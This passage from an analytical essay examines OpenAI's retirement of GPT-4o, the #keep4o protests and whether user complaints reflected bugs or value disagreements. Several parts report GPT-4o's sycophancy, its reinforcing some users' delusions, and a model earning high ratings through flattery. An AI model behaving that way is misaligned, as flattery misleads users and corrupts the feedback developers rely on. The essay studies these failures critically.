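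The next day Sam Altman announced that paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reproduces a post in which he admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways". He also said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on.

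A mistake of this kind isn't necessarily a specification error. OpenAI meant to retire GPT-4o and did so, and users objected to the decision itself. GPT-5's manner is harder to classify. If OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to suit these users and misjudged their tastes, the model wasn't what the company intended. OpenAI later said that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which fits this explanation. But Wu notes that OpenAI listed reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. OpenAI may have wanted to reduce some of the warmth that users missed.

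Two studies examined what the protesters wrote on X under the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to the model and 13% a practical dependence on it. "The Human-AI connection is not a bug," one user wrote. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. Each post could count towards two reasons.

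| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

Many of these people were disagreeing with OpenAI about what a good model is like, or about who should choose it, rather than reporting a fault. This is the clearest value disagreement in the case. The posts are weak evidence of how common such views were, because Lai's came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts.

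The protesters weren't asking for the April update either, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. They may have liked a milder form of its sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* says that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before April. But the hashtag doesn't distinguish a wish for warmth from a wish for flattery.

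### Did GPT-4o change its users?

GPT-4o may also have created some of the preferences people cited in its defence. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators can control such a model's behaviour only until attachment to it becomes widespread. If this is right, GPT-4o's users resemble Bob, who came to approve of conspiracy theories because a system showed them to him.

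Wu's findings fit this suggestion, because many posts describe trust and shared habits that grew through long use. They fit equally well with the idea that people had always wanted a patient listener and finally found one. We could tell the two explanations apart only with a record of what these people wanted before they used GPT-4o, but Lai and Wu studied only public posts from after the protest began.

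Even proof of drift wouldn't show that the new preference deserves less weight. Most people want to keep their friends only because they have met them, and that doesn't make the preference count for less. It would matter more if the model had won its users' affection by deceiving them or encouraging them to depend on it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered more control over warmth and style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weak evidence that tastes had moved on. Only paying subscribers had got the model back, so if the figure counts all users, most of them couldn't have chosen it. Wu also describes how, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.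 Many people wanted GPT-4o for those conversations, and some may have stopped choosing it because they no longer reliably got it. And 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025 would still be 700,000 people.

### Two ways to misuse the labels

Calling a value choice a bug hides who made the choice. In November 2025, according to Wu, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The phrase doesn't specify whose target the model missed, though it sounds like an engineering finding. The model may well have missed OpenAI's target, but many users thought it met theirs. People can't dispute a bug fix the way they can dispute a decision, so if OpenAI retires a model because it disapproves of how people rely on it, users are entitled to be told that it was a decision and given the reasons.

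Even in April, when there was a real fault, the label could conceal a management decision. Willison (2025) called the incident "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's long account to a good report on a service outage. The description is fair, but an outage seldom involves managers setting aside their testers' doubts, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI deserves some credit for describing that decision in its own account.

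The opposite misuse excuses the developer. After the April update, OpenAI could have pointed to the trial users who liked the model and said that tastes differ. It came close to this in its first statement, where it wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. That observation is true, and offering a choice makes sense when people want different tones. But it doesn't fix a model that urges someone to act on an impulse, behavior OpenAI never intended for anybody. If OpenAI had made the choice of personalities its main response, it would have treated its own mistake as a matter of customer preference. It withdrew the update, though, so this criticism doesn't apply to what it did.

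A developer can misuse the label "bug" to justify changing something that users like, or "a matter of taste" to justify keeping something that harms them. Outsiders can check either claim against what the developer published beforehand, as they could with the Model Spec in April. They had much less to check against in August, because OpenAI had given users no clear standard for when it would withdraw a model.

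### Revising without a label

Some would put less effort into labels and more into a good process for revising objectives. If misspecification is routine, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue, every developer will have to revise its objectives. Many safeguards also help whichever of the three categories a problem falls into. Platformer recommends that companies give several months' notice before withdrawing a model, give users more control and tell them which model is answering. After April, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch and to announce even subtle updates.

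Lai's study offers some support for this view. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the 1,410 posts with little or no mention of lost choice. Lai concludes that the way a company makes a change can matter as much as the change itself. The sample of 31 is tiny, and people who were already angry may have used both kinds of language.

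Labels also matter less in an emergency. In April OpenAI changed the model's instructions on a Sunday night and started the full rollback on Monday, before it fully understood the cause. In August it restored GPT-4o without first deciding whether users' attachment was healthy. These steps were easy to reverse, so OpenAI could take them before deciding what kind of failure it faced.

But a revision process needs a way to interpret feedback. OpenAI already had such a process in April, and users' ratings were part of it. The company treated approval as evidence that it was nearing its target, when the model was partly earning that approval by flattery. More feedback of the same kind would have made things worse. To discount the ratings, somebody had to judge that they were a bad proxy, which is a diagnosis of specification error.

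In a value disagreement, more feedback can show what people want but not who should prevail. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for six months and made its successors warmer, but then retired it anyway. Those who thought the choice was OpenAI's to make could find this process reasonable, but it would not satisfy anyone who thought users had a right to keep the model, because users got more notice the second time but still had no say in the decision.
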